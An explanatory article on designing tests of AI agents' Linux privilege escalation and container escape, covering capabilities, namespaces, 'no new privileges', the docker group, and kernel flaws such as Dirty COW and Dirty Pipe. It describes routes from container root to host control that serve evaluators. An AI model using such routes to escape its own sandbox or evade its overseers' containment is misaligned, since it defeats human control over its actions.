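# Kernel exploits and privilege escalation in container-based and VM-based tests of AI agents

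## Kernels, containers, virtual machines and privilege

Privilege escalation is the stage of an attack in which someone with limited access to a computer gains more authority over it than its owner granted. On Linux, which runs most servers, the usual aim is to become root, the administrator account with user ID 0. Researchers now test whether AI agents can do this. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. Many of these tests run the target in a container, and others run it in a virtual machine. Both look like a separate computer to anyone logged in, but only the virtual machine has its own kernel.

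The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, devices and permissions for every other program. Suppose, for example, that a program running under an ordinary account tries to read /etc/shadow, the file where Linux stores users' scrambled passwords.

### One request on an ordinary Linux machine

The program cannot fetch the file from the disk by itself because processors run ordinary programs in a restricted mode. This mode blocks certain instructions and all access to the kernel's own memory, as Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on automating kernel attacks. The program has to request the file from the kernel with a system call. System calls are the basic interface between applications and the kernel, according to the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page. Programmers usually make them through a library function, which puts the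 details of the request where the kernel expects them and hands over control.

Within the kernel, the virtual file system handles the request to open a file (Gooch, 1999, *Overview of the Linux Virtual File System*). It translates the file's path into an inode, the record that describes the file, using a cache in memory and reading from the disk when the cache lacks an entry. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page, the kernel works through the path one name at a time. It starts at the process's root directory, written "/" (which is unrelated to the root account), looks up "etc" there, and then looks up "shadow" inside "etc". At each directory, it checks that the process has permission to search it.

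The kernel then checks the file itself. Every file has nine permission bits, in three groups of three, with one bit in each group for reading, one for writing and one for executing. The first group applies if the process has the same user ID as the file's owner, the second if the process belongs to the file's group, and the third to everybody else. The third group applies to the program in this example, and on a typical system it grants no access to /etc/shadow, so the kernel returns a "Permission denied" error. If the check had passed, the kernel would have created a record of the open file and given the program a number to refer to it in later reads.

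On traditional Unix systems, a process with user ID 0 skipped all of these checks. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's authority into separate powers called capabilities, which an administrator or a program can switch on and off individually, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page. One capability overrides the permission bits on files. Another allows a process to load kernel modules, which are pieces of code added to a running kernel. A third covers so many administrative jobs, including mounting file systems, that the manual calls it "the new root". Before a privileged operation, the kernel checks whether the process holds the right capability, so a process can have user ID 0 and still lack most of root's usual powers.

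Kernel code does all of this checking, so the checks are only as reliable as that code. Loadable modules, which include many drivers (the software that operates devices), run with the same privileges as the rest of the kernel, so a serious mistake in any of them can defeat the permission check on every file.

### The same request in a container

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine they run on, called the host. A container has no kernel of its own, so when a program in it tries to read /etc/shadow, it makes the same system call to the host's kernel as a program outside the container would. The kernel then runs the same lookup and checks the same nine permission bits.

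The processes in a container have their own mount namespace, so "/" leads them to a different tree of files, and "/etc/shadow" is the container's own copy. The host's password file is still on the disk, but no path inside the container normally leads to it. A namespace wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own isolated instance of it (Linux manual, *namespaces(7)*). Linux has eight types, which cover mounts, process IDs, user and group IDs, network devices and ports, host names, certain channels for communication between processes, some of the clocks, and the view of control groups. Namespaces do not divide devices, according to *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017), a report for the US standards agency NIST. Everything on the host also shares the time of day and the kernel's store of keys.

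The container's files come from a container image. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) defines an image as a package of all the files required to run a container. An image should hold only the application's own programs and libraries, because the host's kernel supplies the remaining operating system functions.

Three more kernel features normally complete a container:

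- Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a set of processes can use. They stop one container from starving the others, but they do nothing to keep it away from the others' data.
- A reduced set of capabilities limits what root can do inside. Docker, a company whose software runs many of the world's containers, keeps a short list of permitted capabilities and drops the rest, so that root in a container is much weaker than root on the host.
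- A seccomp filter is a list of rules about which system calls a process may make at all. Docker's default filter disables around 44 of more than 300.

The seccomp filter acts before the kernel looks at any file. Docker's default rules allow ordinary requests to open a file but block a related call that opens a file by an internal identifier instead of a path, because attackers once used it to break out of containers. Many of the other blocked calls, such as those that load modules or restart the machine, also need a capability that Docker withholds, so two separate checks prevent them. Docker describes the default filter as "moderately protective", since a stricter one would stop some ordinary applications from working.

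Even with these features, a program in a container uses the host's kernel directly, with no second operating system in between. The same kernel hides the host's files from the container, so a program that gained control of it would also control the namespaces, the capabilities and the filter.

### The same request in a virtual machine

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that boots its own kernel and is run by software called a hypervisor. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018) describes the hypervisor's main job as keeping the operating systems of different VMs apart while they share one physical machine, much as an ordinary kernel keeps programs apart. Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware, and others on top of a conventional operating system.

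In a VM, a program that tries to read /etc/shadow makes its system call to the VM's own kernel, usually called the guest kernel. The guest kernel resolves the path, reads the permission bits and returns "Permission denied". The physical machine's kernel takes no part in that decision. It has no record of the VM's user accounts and does not receive the path.

The hypervisor becomes involved at a lower level. If the guest kernel needs data that is not yet in memory, it requests blocks from what appears to be a disk. In many set-ups that disk is really a large file on the physical machine, and hypervisor software finds the blocks there and passes them back. The hypervisor has to ensure that the VM is allowed to use that disk and cannot access another VM's memory, but it does not check whether a particular user inside the VM may read a particular file. Processors help keep VMs separate with features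 that confine each VM to its own memory, and others that stop a device from writing into memory outside the VM it serves.

An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls everything inside that VM but still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the physical machine. That would require a further flaw or a mistake in the set-up. Hypervisors do have flaws of their own, and a hypervisor can also give a VM direct use of a physical device, which removes part of the separation.

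People often run containers inside a VM, as most cloud customers do. The VM is then the containers' host, and its guest kernel checks their requests. "Host" therefore means the machine, physical or virtual, whose kernel the containers share.

### Two kinds of local privilege escalation

Kurmus and colleagues define privilege escalation as obtaining greater privileges than the system has granted. It is local when the attacker can already run programs on the machine under an ordinary account, rather than only send it traffic over a network. An agent that breaks into a web server and is logged in under the server's low-privilege account is in this position. It can then gain higher privileges in two broad ways.

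One way to escalate privileges is to use a misconfiguration, a mistake in how somebody set up the machine's programs or accounts. For example, root might run a clean-up script every hour that an administrator has left open for anyone to edit. Or an ordinary account might be allowed to give orders to Docker's background service, which normally runs as root and can start a container with unrestricted access to the host's whole file system. Docker therefore warns that only trusted users should control the service. In both cases, all the code works as designed, including the kernel's permission check, which lets the attacker open /etc/shadow because the process now has root's authority.

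The other way is through the kernel. The attacker's program makes a series of system calls that trigger a flaw in kernel code. Such exploits typically let the attacker either run their own code inside the kernel or read and write its memory at will, Kurmus and colleagues write, and the attacker uses that power to give an ordinary process administrator rights. The kernel still checks permissions on /etc/shadow afterwards, but it relies on records the attacker has changed.

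Bugs in programs such as sudo, which lets chosen users run commands as root, fall between kernel exploits and misconfigurations. For a test designer they resemble misconfigurations, because the faulty program is an ordinary file that the designer can include in a container image.

The two routes also require different work. To use a misconfiguration, an attacker mostly has to search carefully and recognise the mistake. A kernel exploit has to be engineered, which Kurmus and colleagues divide into five steps: find a flaw, find an input that reaches it, work out how much control it gives, choose a strategy for turning that control into the desired result, and combine the pieces into a working program. The strategy may need a second flaw to get around one of the kernel's defences. Someone who only wants to crash the machine can often stop after the second step. In August 2025 the same survey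 said that finding bugs takes little effort, because automated tools search the Linux kernel continuously, but that exploiting them takes a lot of skilled work.

Containers can both reduce and increase the amount of kernel code that an attacker can reach. A seccomp filter reduces it by blocking some system calls. Docker blocks the calls for io_uring, a system for fast input and output, because its vulnerabilities have allowed programs to break out of containers. Namespaces can expose more kernel code because they let unprivileged users do things that Linux traditionally reserved for root, such as mounting certain file systems or creating network interfaces.

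### How evaluators test an agent

A typical test of hacking ability gives the agent a goal in plain language and a shell, a text interface for running commands. The agent writes a command, the testing software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent succeeds or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. To score the attempt automatically, evaluators often hide a flag, a secret string that only a successful attack should reveal. In a test of privilege escalation, the flag can be in a file that only root may read, like /etc/shadow in the example above. The agent scores when trying to read the file returns its contents instead of "Permission denied".

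One such test may need hundreds of fresh targets, because an agent may delete files or break services in any attempt. Fifty tasks with ten attempts each, for example, need five hundred. Containers are attractive here because starting one means starting a few processes, which usually takes about a second, whereas a VM has to boot an operating system first. A container also needs no memory for its own kernel, so one machine can hold many more containers than VMs. Chandramouli's 2017 report gave similar reasons for the spread of containers in business: short development and deployment cycles, efficient use of resources, and tools that automate the work.

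Images are just as easy to copy. Developers design them to move between machines without modification, and Chandramouli and colleagues note that running a container leaves its image unchanged because the container works on a copy. An evaluator can therefore discard a broken target and start the next attempt from the same files. The evaluator can also publish the image so that another laboratory can start from those files, but that laboratory will run them on its own machines' kernel, which may differ.

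## What root inside a container shows

An agent that has escalated its privileges, or seems to have, usually checks which account it is now using. Output that starts with "uid=0" means the account is root. On a machine without containers, root normally has control of the machine, but a root process in a container may not even be able to set the clock.

Before allowing a privileged operation, the kernel checks whether the process has the required capability and in which user namespace. A user namespace lets a process be root inside it while remaining an ordinary user outside.

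### Five meanings of "root"

| What "root" refers to | Load a kernel module? | Mount the host's disk? | Read another container's files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ID 0 in a user namespace that an ordinary user created | No | No | Only files the ordinary account could already read |
| User ID 0 in a default Docker container | No | No | No, unless someone has shared a directory with both containers |
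| Root in a privileged container | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the host's disk |
| Root on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of the kernel | No need: the attacker can already change the running kernel | Yes | Yes |

The answers about modules apply only if the kernel accepts the module. An administrator can set a kernel to load only modules with an approved signature, or to load none.

**User ID 0 in a user namespace.** A process can become root in a user namespace without an attack. Since Linux 3.8, an ordinary process has been able to create a user namespace and receive a full set of capabilities there, unless an administrator has turned the feature off. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, the process has no capabilities in the namespace it came from, and its new ones apply only to resources that belong to the new namespace. It can, for example, mount a file system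 held in memory. Loading a kernel module or changing the time affects the whole machine, so the kernel requires the capability in the initial user namespace, which exists from boot. Mounting a file system stored on a disk also requires the capability there.

When such a process opens a file, the kernel translates its user ID back to the initial namespace. An unprivileged user can map only their own ID. If user 1000 becomes root this way and tries to read the host's /etc/shadow, the kernel checks the permission bits for user 1000 and returns "Permission denied". A scoring script that only searched the agent's output for "uid=0" would still record a success. ExploitGym, a benchmark built on known vulnerabilities, avoids this by placing its flag where namespace root cannot access it.

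**User ID 0 in a default Docker container.** Docker can map a container's root to a nonzero user ID on the host, but doesn't by default. Container root therefore has user ID 0 on the host too. It has few capabilities, but they apply in the initial user namespace. In an example from Docker, a root shell in a default container tries to mount an empty in-memory file system, and the kernel blocks it. Root in a fresh user namespace could have mounted it, so neither kind of root is simply more powerful than the other.

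Container root has the capability that overrides file permission bits, but it can't reach another container's files because no path leads to them. If an operator shares one host directory with two containers, root in either can normally read what the other stores there. Docker believes an intruder with container root will find it much harder to do serious damage or reach the host, but warns that the default capabilities and shared directories may leave a container incompletely isolated, especially when combined with a kernel vulnerability.

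**Root in a privileged container.** Docker's privileged mode removes most of these limits. It grants the container every capability, turns off the seccomp filter and the default AppArmor and SELinux access rules, and gives the container access to all the host's devices. People use it for jobs such as running Docker inside Docker. Docker warns that a container in this mode can get a root shell on the host and take control of the system. An agent with root in such a container can therefore take control of the host without finding another flaw, because the evaluator has already removed the barriers.

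A root process on the host holds its capabilities in the initial user namespace and normally has the full set. According to the Linux manual, these capabilities allow it to load kernel modules, trace any process, open the device that represents physical memory, and load a replacement kernel for the machine to start. Host root also controls the disk, where the containers' files are stored in ordinary directories.

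**Control of the kernel.** Capabilities no longer limit an attacker who controls the kernel. An agent might gain this control directly from an ordinary account in a container by exploiting a kernel flaw, or from host root by loading a module, which requires no flaw. Only the first route is evidence of skill at kernel exploitation, so a test report should give the route along with the result. If the containers run in a VM, the hypervisor still separates the agent from the physical machine.

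### What the capability mask adds to "uid=0"

Linux shows a process's capabilities as a mask, a number in which each binary digit (bit) is 1 if the process holds a particular capability and 0 if it doesn't. The documentation for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, gives the mask of a root process in an ordinary container as 00000000a80425fb. The number is in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. The eight leading zeros represent no held capabilities. The other eight digits decode as follows.

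| Digit | Bits | Ones | What the process may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1010 | 2 | Attach capabilities to files; write to the kernel's audit log |
| 8 | 1000 | 1 | Create device files |
| 0 | 0000 | 0 | Nothing |
| 4 | 0100 | 1 | Change its root directory |
| 2 | 0010 | 1 | Send and receive raw network packets |
| 5 | 0101 | 2 | Use network ports below 1024; lower its own capability limits |
| f | 1111 | 4 | Change its user ID; change its group ID; send signals to any process it can see; edit a file without clearing its set-user-ID mark |
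| b | 1011 | 3 | Change settings on files it does not own; override permission bits; change a file's owner |

The 14 ones match the 14 capabilities that Red Hat, which develops a version of Linux, lists as Docker's defaults. The February 2026 edition of the Linux manual describes 41 capabilities, so root in a default container lacks 27, including those for loading kernel modules, setting the clock and tracing arbitrary processes. A process with all 41 would show 000001ffffffffff.

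Some of the 14 capabilities look more powerful than they are. For instance, root in a container can create a device file for the host's disk but still can't read the disk, because control groups also limit which devices each container may use.

Capabilities differ in how much power they give, so 14 out of 41 is not about a third of root's power. Adding the capability that the manual calls "the new root" to a default container changes the mask's one zero digit, giving a82425fb, with 15 ones. The process can then mount file systems and do many other administrative jobs. Adding the capability to load modules instead gives a80525fb. Either change alters one digit in a log that few people would read closely. Red Hat cites an analysis by grsecurity, a project that hardens the Linux kernel, which found that many single capabilities give close to full access to the system.

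Even the capability mask doesn't show which user namespace the capabilities apply in. A process that has just become root in its own namespace can have all 41 bits set and still be unable to load a kernel module. The Linux manual also describes how to set up a program that gives its user an effective user ID of 0 but no capabilities. A process with "uid=0" may therefore have 0, 14 or 41 capabilities, and the 41 may apply only inside a namespace.

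The kernel keeps a user-ID map for each process, which lists the first ID inside the namespace, the matching ID outside, and how many IDs the map covers. The Linux man-pages give the initial namespace's map as 0, 0 and 4294967295, which is the whole range. For account 1000 acting as root in its own namespace, the map would be 0, 1000 and 1. An evaluator who logs the user ID, the mask and this map can usually tell which kind of root the agent had. The map is not proof, since a privileged process can create a new namespace in which every ID maps to itself.

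If root owns the flag file and its permission bits let the owner read it, any process with the real user ID 0 can open it without using a capability. A flag inside a container therefore also shows only that the agent reached the container's root account. To test for more, the evaluator has to put the flag somewhere that only a process with greater authority can reach, such as on the host's disk.

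### An agent that starts as root

Containers often start as root. The shell opens as root in both of Docker's examples of mounting a file system, and the web server in the Kubernetes example also runs as root. If an evaluator builds a target like this and does not choose another account, the agent has user ID 0 before its first command. It would then be wrong to report that the agent became root, and reading a flag from a root-only file would show little more than that the agent can open a file.

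The same problem can be harder to spot when the agent's account can use sudo without a password, which some evaluators allow so that it can install tools. Others give the agent root in one container to work in and a separate container to attack. In that setup, "uid=0" from the agent's own workspace does not show that the agent has root on the target. Evaluators can catch most of these errors by trying to read the flag from the agent's starting account before the test begins, which should return "Permission denied".

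A test can still measure something useful when the agent starts as root, such as whether the agent can escape the container. Testing for escape requires a separate flag placed outside the container.

### An ordinary user who becomes root in the container

Suppose instead that the agent starts under an ordinary account. An administrator has turned on the set-user-ID bit for a backup program owned by root, so the program runs with root's authority no matter who starts it. The program also lets the user choose a helper script for it to run. The agent finds the program, recognises the mistake and uses it to get a root shell, which is local privilege escalation by any reasonable definition.

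How much authority it gains depends on the capability bounding set, a per-process limit on what a process can acquire by starting another program. When an ordinary user starts a set-user-ID-root program, the kernel behaves as if the file granted every capability and then applies this limit. For a program file with no capabilities of its own attached, the Linux manual gives the result as:

new permitted set = inheritable set ∪ bounding set

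The inheritable set holds the capabilities a process can carry over when it starts another program. In a default Docker container, it adds nothing beyond the bounding set, which has the 14 capabilities in the mask above, so the agent ends up with 14. In an ordinary VM, the bounding set is full, and the same mistake gives the agent all 41. A process can remove capabilities from its bounding set but can never restore them, so programs in the container cannot get the missing 27 back by starting a set-user-ID program, as Red Hat also points out.

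The agent does the same work in the container and the VM. It has to look through the installed programs, notice that one of them runs as root and accepts instructions it should not, and exploit it. The number of capabilities the kernel then grants, whether 14 or 41, does not affect how hard the mistake was to find. Getting root in a container is therefore good evidence of a skill that also works on real servers. Researchers have tested this skill separately with twelve misconfiguration scenarios in VMs.

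A container may nevertheless give the agent less to search. Docker notes that a typical server runs several processes as root, including remote login, scheduled jobs and logging, while a container leaves almost all of these to the infrastructure around it. The example of an hourly clean-up script that anyone can edit works in a container only if the designer installs and starts a scheduler. Passing a test on a target with one web server and one odd program is weaker evidence that an agent could find such a mistake on a busy machine, where it would first have to rule out many harmless oddities.

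Some misconfigurations also behave differently in a container than in a VM. An administrator can attach individual capabilities to a program file instead of making it set-user-ID. One capability lets a process read any file. Docker's 14 default capabilities do not include it, although they include the broader power to override permission bits. According to the Linux manual, the kernel will not start a program if its file is set to make its capabilities take effect at once and the bounding set lacks any of them. A task that gives a program the read capability this way works in the VM but fails in a default container. In the VM, the agent could use that program to read a root-only flag without ever having user ID 0, so a scorer that waited for "uid=0" would miss the success.

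### The "no new privileges" setting

A target can also look normal but be impossible to solve. Since version 3.5, Linux has had a per-process setting called "no new privileges". Once a process has this setting, nothing can switch it off, and every program the process starts inherits it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, set-user-ID bits then no longer change the user ID, and file capabilities add no privileges. According to Docker, commands such as su and sudo stop working in a container with this setting.

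The backup program from the example above would still be in the image, with its set-user-ID mark in place. The agent could find the program, understand the mistake and exploit it correctly, but the attempt would fail because the program would start under the agent's own account.

Docker does not turn the setting on by default, according to a Kubernetes design document, but there are good reasons for a laboratory to do so. The security company Tenable recommends it in its list of checks for Docker, under *5.26 Ensure that the container is restricted from acquiring additional privileges*. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also recommends it and notes that an administrator can apply it to every container through the configuration of Docker's background service. Kubernetes has its own switch, allowPrivilegeEscalation, described in *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container*.

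None of this is part of the container image, so two laboratories can run the same files and get different results if only one has followed ordinary security advice. The cause is hard to find because, according to Datadog, Docker's usual command for inspecting a container does not show the service-wide setting, and a container keeps whatever setting applied when Docker created it. An old container and a new one from the same image can therefore behave differently on one machine.

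The failure sometimes produces an error message. In *Issue using "sudo" in container*, a question on the Jupyter notebook forum, a user quotes sudo's message, which names the "no new privileges" setting and suggests changing the container's configuration. The user had already tried that by allowing privilege escalation and requesting privileged mode, but it had no effect. Kubernetes always leaves "no new privileges" off in privileged mode, so the user's change presumably never reached the container. Unlike this user, an agent inside the target cannot change the configuration, and it would probably see no such message from a home-made set-user-ID program.

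The setting leaves some tasks solvable because it affects only the authority that a process gains by starting a program. A scheduler that already runs as root can still run a clean-up script that the agent has edited, and a kernel exploit can still change the agent's user ID in the kernel's records without starting a set-user-ID program. If 15 of 20 tasks need a set-user-ID program, the highest possible score drops from 100% to 25%, and the result looks like that of a weak agent rather than a broken test. The evaluator can rule this out by running a known solution to each task on the same machine, with the same settings, before counting any failure against the agent.

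### Membership of the docker group

On a machine with Docker, checking for "uid=0" can also understate an agent's privileges. Docker's background service, which normally runs as root, accepts commands through a socket, a special file that programs use to exchange messages. Members of the "docker" group can use that socket. Docker warns in its installation guide that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user".

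This is because the service carries out commands with its own privileges, not those of the user who sends them, even when the command is to give a new container access to the host's whole file system. By default, anyone who can reach the service's socket can use every command, according to iximiuz Labs, a training site for server software. An agent in the docker group may therefore keep user ID 1000 throughout and still read or change any file on the host. Doing so shows that the agent recognises what access the group membership gives.

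All of this depends on which machine the service runs on. Membership in the "docker" group inside a container gives no access if the container has no Docker socket. Docker also has a rootless mode, in which the service runs without root privileges and so cannot grant them.

To include this misconfiguration in a container, a designer has to supply a working Docker service, and both obvious ways of doing so are dangerous. Sharing the host's socket with the container gives it full control of the host's Docker service, so the agent would be attacking the evaluator's own machine. Running a second Docker service inside the container normally requires privileged mode, which also puts the host within reach. A VM largely avoids the problem because the service's host is the VM itself, and gaining root there is the intended goal of the task. Docker recommends rootless mode or a VM for stronger isolation.

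### What "the agent got root" supports

A reader can mistake root access inside a container for control of a machine, or discount a real skill because the agent showed it in a container.

| What happened | What the result supports | Misreading to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The agent created a user namespace and is root inside it | It can use a documented Linux feature | Counting this as escalation |
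| The agent started as root in the container | Nothing about escalation | Saying that it "became" root |
| An ordinary user became root in a default container through a misconfiguration | Skill at finding and using that kind of mistake, which would also work on a server with the same mistake | Claiming control of the host, or dismissing the skill because the target was a container |
| The agent failed a set-user-ID task while "no new privileges" was on | Nothing about whether it could exploit the mistake | Recording a lack of skill |
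| An ordinary user became root in a privileged container | Skill at escalation, with the host now within reach | Crediting the agent with defeating isolation that the evaluator had switched off |
| The agent used the docker group to control the host's Docker service | Authority equal to host root, through a misconfiguration | Scoring a failure because the user ID never became 0, or calling it a kernel exploit |
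| The agent is in a docker group but has no service to reach | Nothing | Treating the group's name as authority |
| The agent went from a default container to root on the host | A real escape; the log must show whether it used a misconfiguration or a code flaw | Assuming that every escape involves a kernel exploit |
| The agent took control of the kernel from an ordinary account | Skill at kernel exploitation, and control of the machine that runs that kernel | Claiming control of the physical machine when the kernel belongs to a VM |

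## Why a container image cannot include a kernel vulnerability

To test whether an agent can take control of a kernel from an ordinary account, an evaluator needs a kernel with a flaw in it. The evaluator can put a faulty version of sudo or a badly configured backup program in a container image, but not a kernel flaw. The argument has three premises:

1. A kernel vulnerability is a mistake in the code of the kernel that is running.
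2. A container image supplies files, but no running kernel.
3. Programs in a container make their system calls to the host's kernel.

Whether the vulnerability is present therefore depends on the host, and nothing in the image can change that.

Three well-known Linux flaws illustrate the first premise. All three are in the kernel, not in a program or library that an image could hold, and each allows an ordinary user to become root. Each has a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a mistake in the kernel's memory management that let ordinary users write to memory they were only allowed to read. CVE-2017-16995 was an arithmetic mistake in the kernel's checker for eBPF programs, small programs that users can load into the kernel, and it made the checker accept some unsafe ones. Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) was a mistake in the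 code for pipes, which pass data between programs, and it let ordinary users overwrite files they were only allowed to read.

A container image cannot supply a running kernel. The Open Container Initiative's *Image Format Specification*, the industry standard, defines an image as a manifest, an optional index, a set of file system layers and a configuration. A designer can copy an old kernel into one of the layers or install an old kernel package with the distribution's tools, but the kernel stays on the disk as an unused file because starting a container only starts processes. Even on an ordinary machine, installing a kernel does not replace the one in use until the machine reboots, and a container has no kernel of its own to reboot. Ubuntu's *USN-3619-1* (2018), which announced a fix for CVE-2017-16995, told users to reboot after the update.

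Some images do contain a kernel intended for use. Fedora's *How to build derived bootc container images* covers images meant for booting physical or virtual machines. A machine that boots from such an image runs the image's kernel, but programs in an ordinary container started from the same image use the host's kernel.

### Old files on a newer kernel

*Not Every Container Has an Operating System Inside* examines the layers of an nginx web server image built on Debian 10. The Debian layer is a copy of that release's files. A container started from the image runs Debian's programs on the host's kernel, and from the inside it looks much like a complete Debian system.

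A container runs the image's files on the host's kernel, so it can lack a kernel flaw that the image's distribution had, or have one that the distribution did not. Max Kellermann, who discovered the Dirty Pipe flaw, reports in *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* that a quick check showed it affected the 5.10 kernel in Debian 11 but not the 4.19 kernel in Debian 10. A designer who wants a Dirty Pipe target might therefore choose a Debian 11 image made before the fix. That container does not have the flaw if the host's kernel is patched, but a Debian 10 container does have it if the host runs an unpatched 5.10 kernel.

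An agent in such a container gets conflicting information. The files identify the system as Debian 10, but if the host runs Debian 13, the kernel version begins with 6.12. An agent that relies on the distribution may spend its attempts on flaws in the 4.19 kernel, which is not running. If it relies on the kernel version instead, it will correctly conclude that those flaws are probably absent, and may give up on a task described as exploitable. The designer could replace the program that prints the version with one that prints "4.19", but the running kernel would be the same and the agent would be misled further.

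The mismatch can also reveal the test. Debian 10 with a 6.12 kernel is ordinary in a container but would be unusual on a server, so an agent told that the target is a company's server has good reason to doubt it. Cyber ranges, the practice networks used to train human defenders, have the same problem. *Evaluation of vulnerability reproducibility in container-based Cyber Range* (2020) warns that differences in behaviour can identify a target as a container, particularly when an attack is aimed at something the container shares with its host. It recommends leaving kernel vulnerabilities out of container-based exercises.

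### Which kernels have which flaws

Linus Torvalds leads the main line of Linux development, called mainline. Stable series branch off from it and receive fixes. Version 4.4.26, for example, is the 26th update to the 4.4 series. The table below covers kernels as the Linux developers release them, before distributions modify them.

| Flaw | First affected version | Fixed releases include |
|---|---|---|
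| Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) | 2.x | 4.4.26, 4.8.3 |
| CVE-2017-16995 | 4.4, and probably 4.1 | 4.4.123, 4.9.72, 4.14.9 |
| Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) | 5.8 | 5.10.102, 5.15.25, 5.16.11 |

OSV's *CVE-2016-5195* (2016), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives the starting point for Dirty COW. *ChangeLog 4.8.3* (2016) and *ChangeLog 4.4.26* (2016) date Torvalds's fix to 13 October 2016 and both releases to 20 October. In his note on the fix, Torvalds calls the flaw "an ancient bug" and recalls a failed attempt to fix it eleven years earlier. Kellermann's *CVE-2022-0847* (2022) gives the range for Dirty Pipe.

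No unmodified mainline kernel has both Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe. Torvalds's fix for Dirty COW was in mainline by October 2016, and the code that made Dirty Pipe exploitable arrived with Linux 5.8 in 2020. Kellermann traces the mistake behind Dirty Pipe to Linux 4.9, where it was harmless, but that release also came after the Dirty COW fix. To test both flaws in one kernel, a designer would have to reintroduce Dirty COW into a newer version. No real server would run such a kernel, so a test on it would be weak evidence about real servers.

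It took longer to establish which kernels had CVE-2017-16995. Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, reported it in December 2017. Horn's *Linux >=4.9* (2017) gave 4.9 as the version that introduced it. LWN's *Privilege escalation via eBPF in Linux 4.9 and beyond* (2017) repeated this, but quoted the kernel developer Ben Hutchings, who advised a precaution on every system running 4.4 or later.

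In March 2018, Horn wrote to the kernel maintainers that the fix had to be backported to 4.4 and probably 4.1, because the mistake mattered in older versions after all. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable series, replied that the patch did not apply to the 4.4 code and asked for one that did. Kroah-Hartman (2018), in *bpf*, then circulated a rewritten patch for review. Horn had tested it on 4.4.122, which still had the flaw. Fully updated 4.4 stable kernels had therefore remained vulnerable for about three months after Horn's first report.

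Official records still reflect the confusion. NVD's *CVE-2017-16995* (2017), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw as affecting Linux "through 4.4". INCIBE's *CVE-2017-16995* (2017), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats that description but lists kernel ranges that begin at 4.9. Read literally, the description excludes 4.9.50 and the list excludes 4.4.50, but both kernels have the flaw. For Dirty Pipe, BGD e-GOV CIRT's *CVE-2022-0847*, an advisory from Bangladesh's government response team, gives only an upper version limit, which would include the 4.19 kernel that Kellermann found unaffected.

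A further complication is that distributions often backport fixes, copying them into an older kernel instead of moving to a newer one. According to Debian's *CVE-2017-16995*, Debian 9 got its fix in package 4.9.65-3+deb9u1, although the Linux developers' own 4.9 series had the flaw until 4.9.72. OSV lists Debian's fix for Dirty COW under 4.7.8-1, which is also lower than 4.8.3. Ubuntu's *Xenial update to 4.4.123 stable release* shows that Ubuntu's developers skipped the fix for CVE-2017-16995 when they took in the changes from 4.4.123, because their kernel already had it.

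An evaluator therefore can't rely on the kernel's version number alone. *KernJC* (2024), which presents a tool for building vulnerable kernels, reports that it is hard to guarantee that a chosen version has the flaw, partly because online databases list the wrong ranges of affected versions. Many flaws are also absent from a kernel built with default settings. A better check is to run a known exploit on the exact kernel the test will use.

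### Running the container on a vulnerable host

An evaluator can still include a kernel vulnerability in a test by running the container on a host whose kernel has the flaw. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of ways to isolate code that AI systems run, notes that in an ordinary container, every host-kernel flaw that unprivileged programs can reach still applies. The container's own restrictions may block some of these flaws, but an agent inside can exploit the rest.

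Suppose an evaluator writes a Dirty COW task, packages it as a container image and runs it on a host with kernel 4.4.1, where the agent can solve it. The evaluator then publishes the image, and three other laboratories run it on their own hosts.

| Host's kernel | Dirty COW | CVE-2017-16995 | Dirty Pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4.1 (the evaluator's) | Present | Present | Absent |
| 4.4.122 | Absent | Present | Absent |
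| 5.10.101 | Absent | Absent | Present |
| 5.10.102 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

All four laboratories have identical images, but only the first has a Dirty COW task. On the second and third hosts, an agent might become root through a different flaw, and a scorer that only checked the flag would record a success at Dirty COW. On the fourth host, an agent that could have exploited all three flaws would fail. The flaw is in the kernel of the evaluator's host rather than in the image, so the evaluator would have to publish that kernel as well for anyone to repeat the test.

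The same evaluator might then add a Dirty Pipe task. No unmodified mainline kernel works for both tasks, so the second one needs another host. In the worst case, twenty kernel tasks would need twenty kernels, each running on its own physical or virtual machine. Booting a separate machine for each kernel loses most of the speed and efficiency of containers.

A vulnerable host also affects the tasks that have nothing to do with kernels. If the evaluator runs twenty misconfiguration tasks on the 4.4.1 host, an agent could ignore the misconfigurations and solve all twenty with one kernel exploit. The scores would then be wrong in the other direction, crediting the agent with a careful search it never made. (The arrangement also endangers the host and every other container on it.)

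Running a container on a vulnerable host makes sense when the test is whether an agent can escape from the container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 such tasks, built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Each attempt gets its own VM, which runs a container with the agent inside, and the flag is in the VM's file system. Six of the tasks concern the kernel or its isolation features, and when a task needs a flawed kernel, the VM runs one. As AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains, an agent that escapes from the container is still confined to the VM. To test only whether an agent can use a kernel flaw to go from an ordinary account to root, an evaluator could leave out the container and give the agent an account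 on the VM.

### The flaws that come with an old kernel

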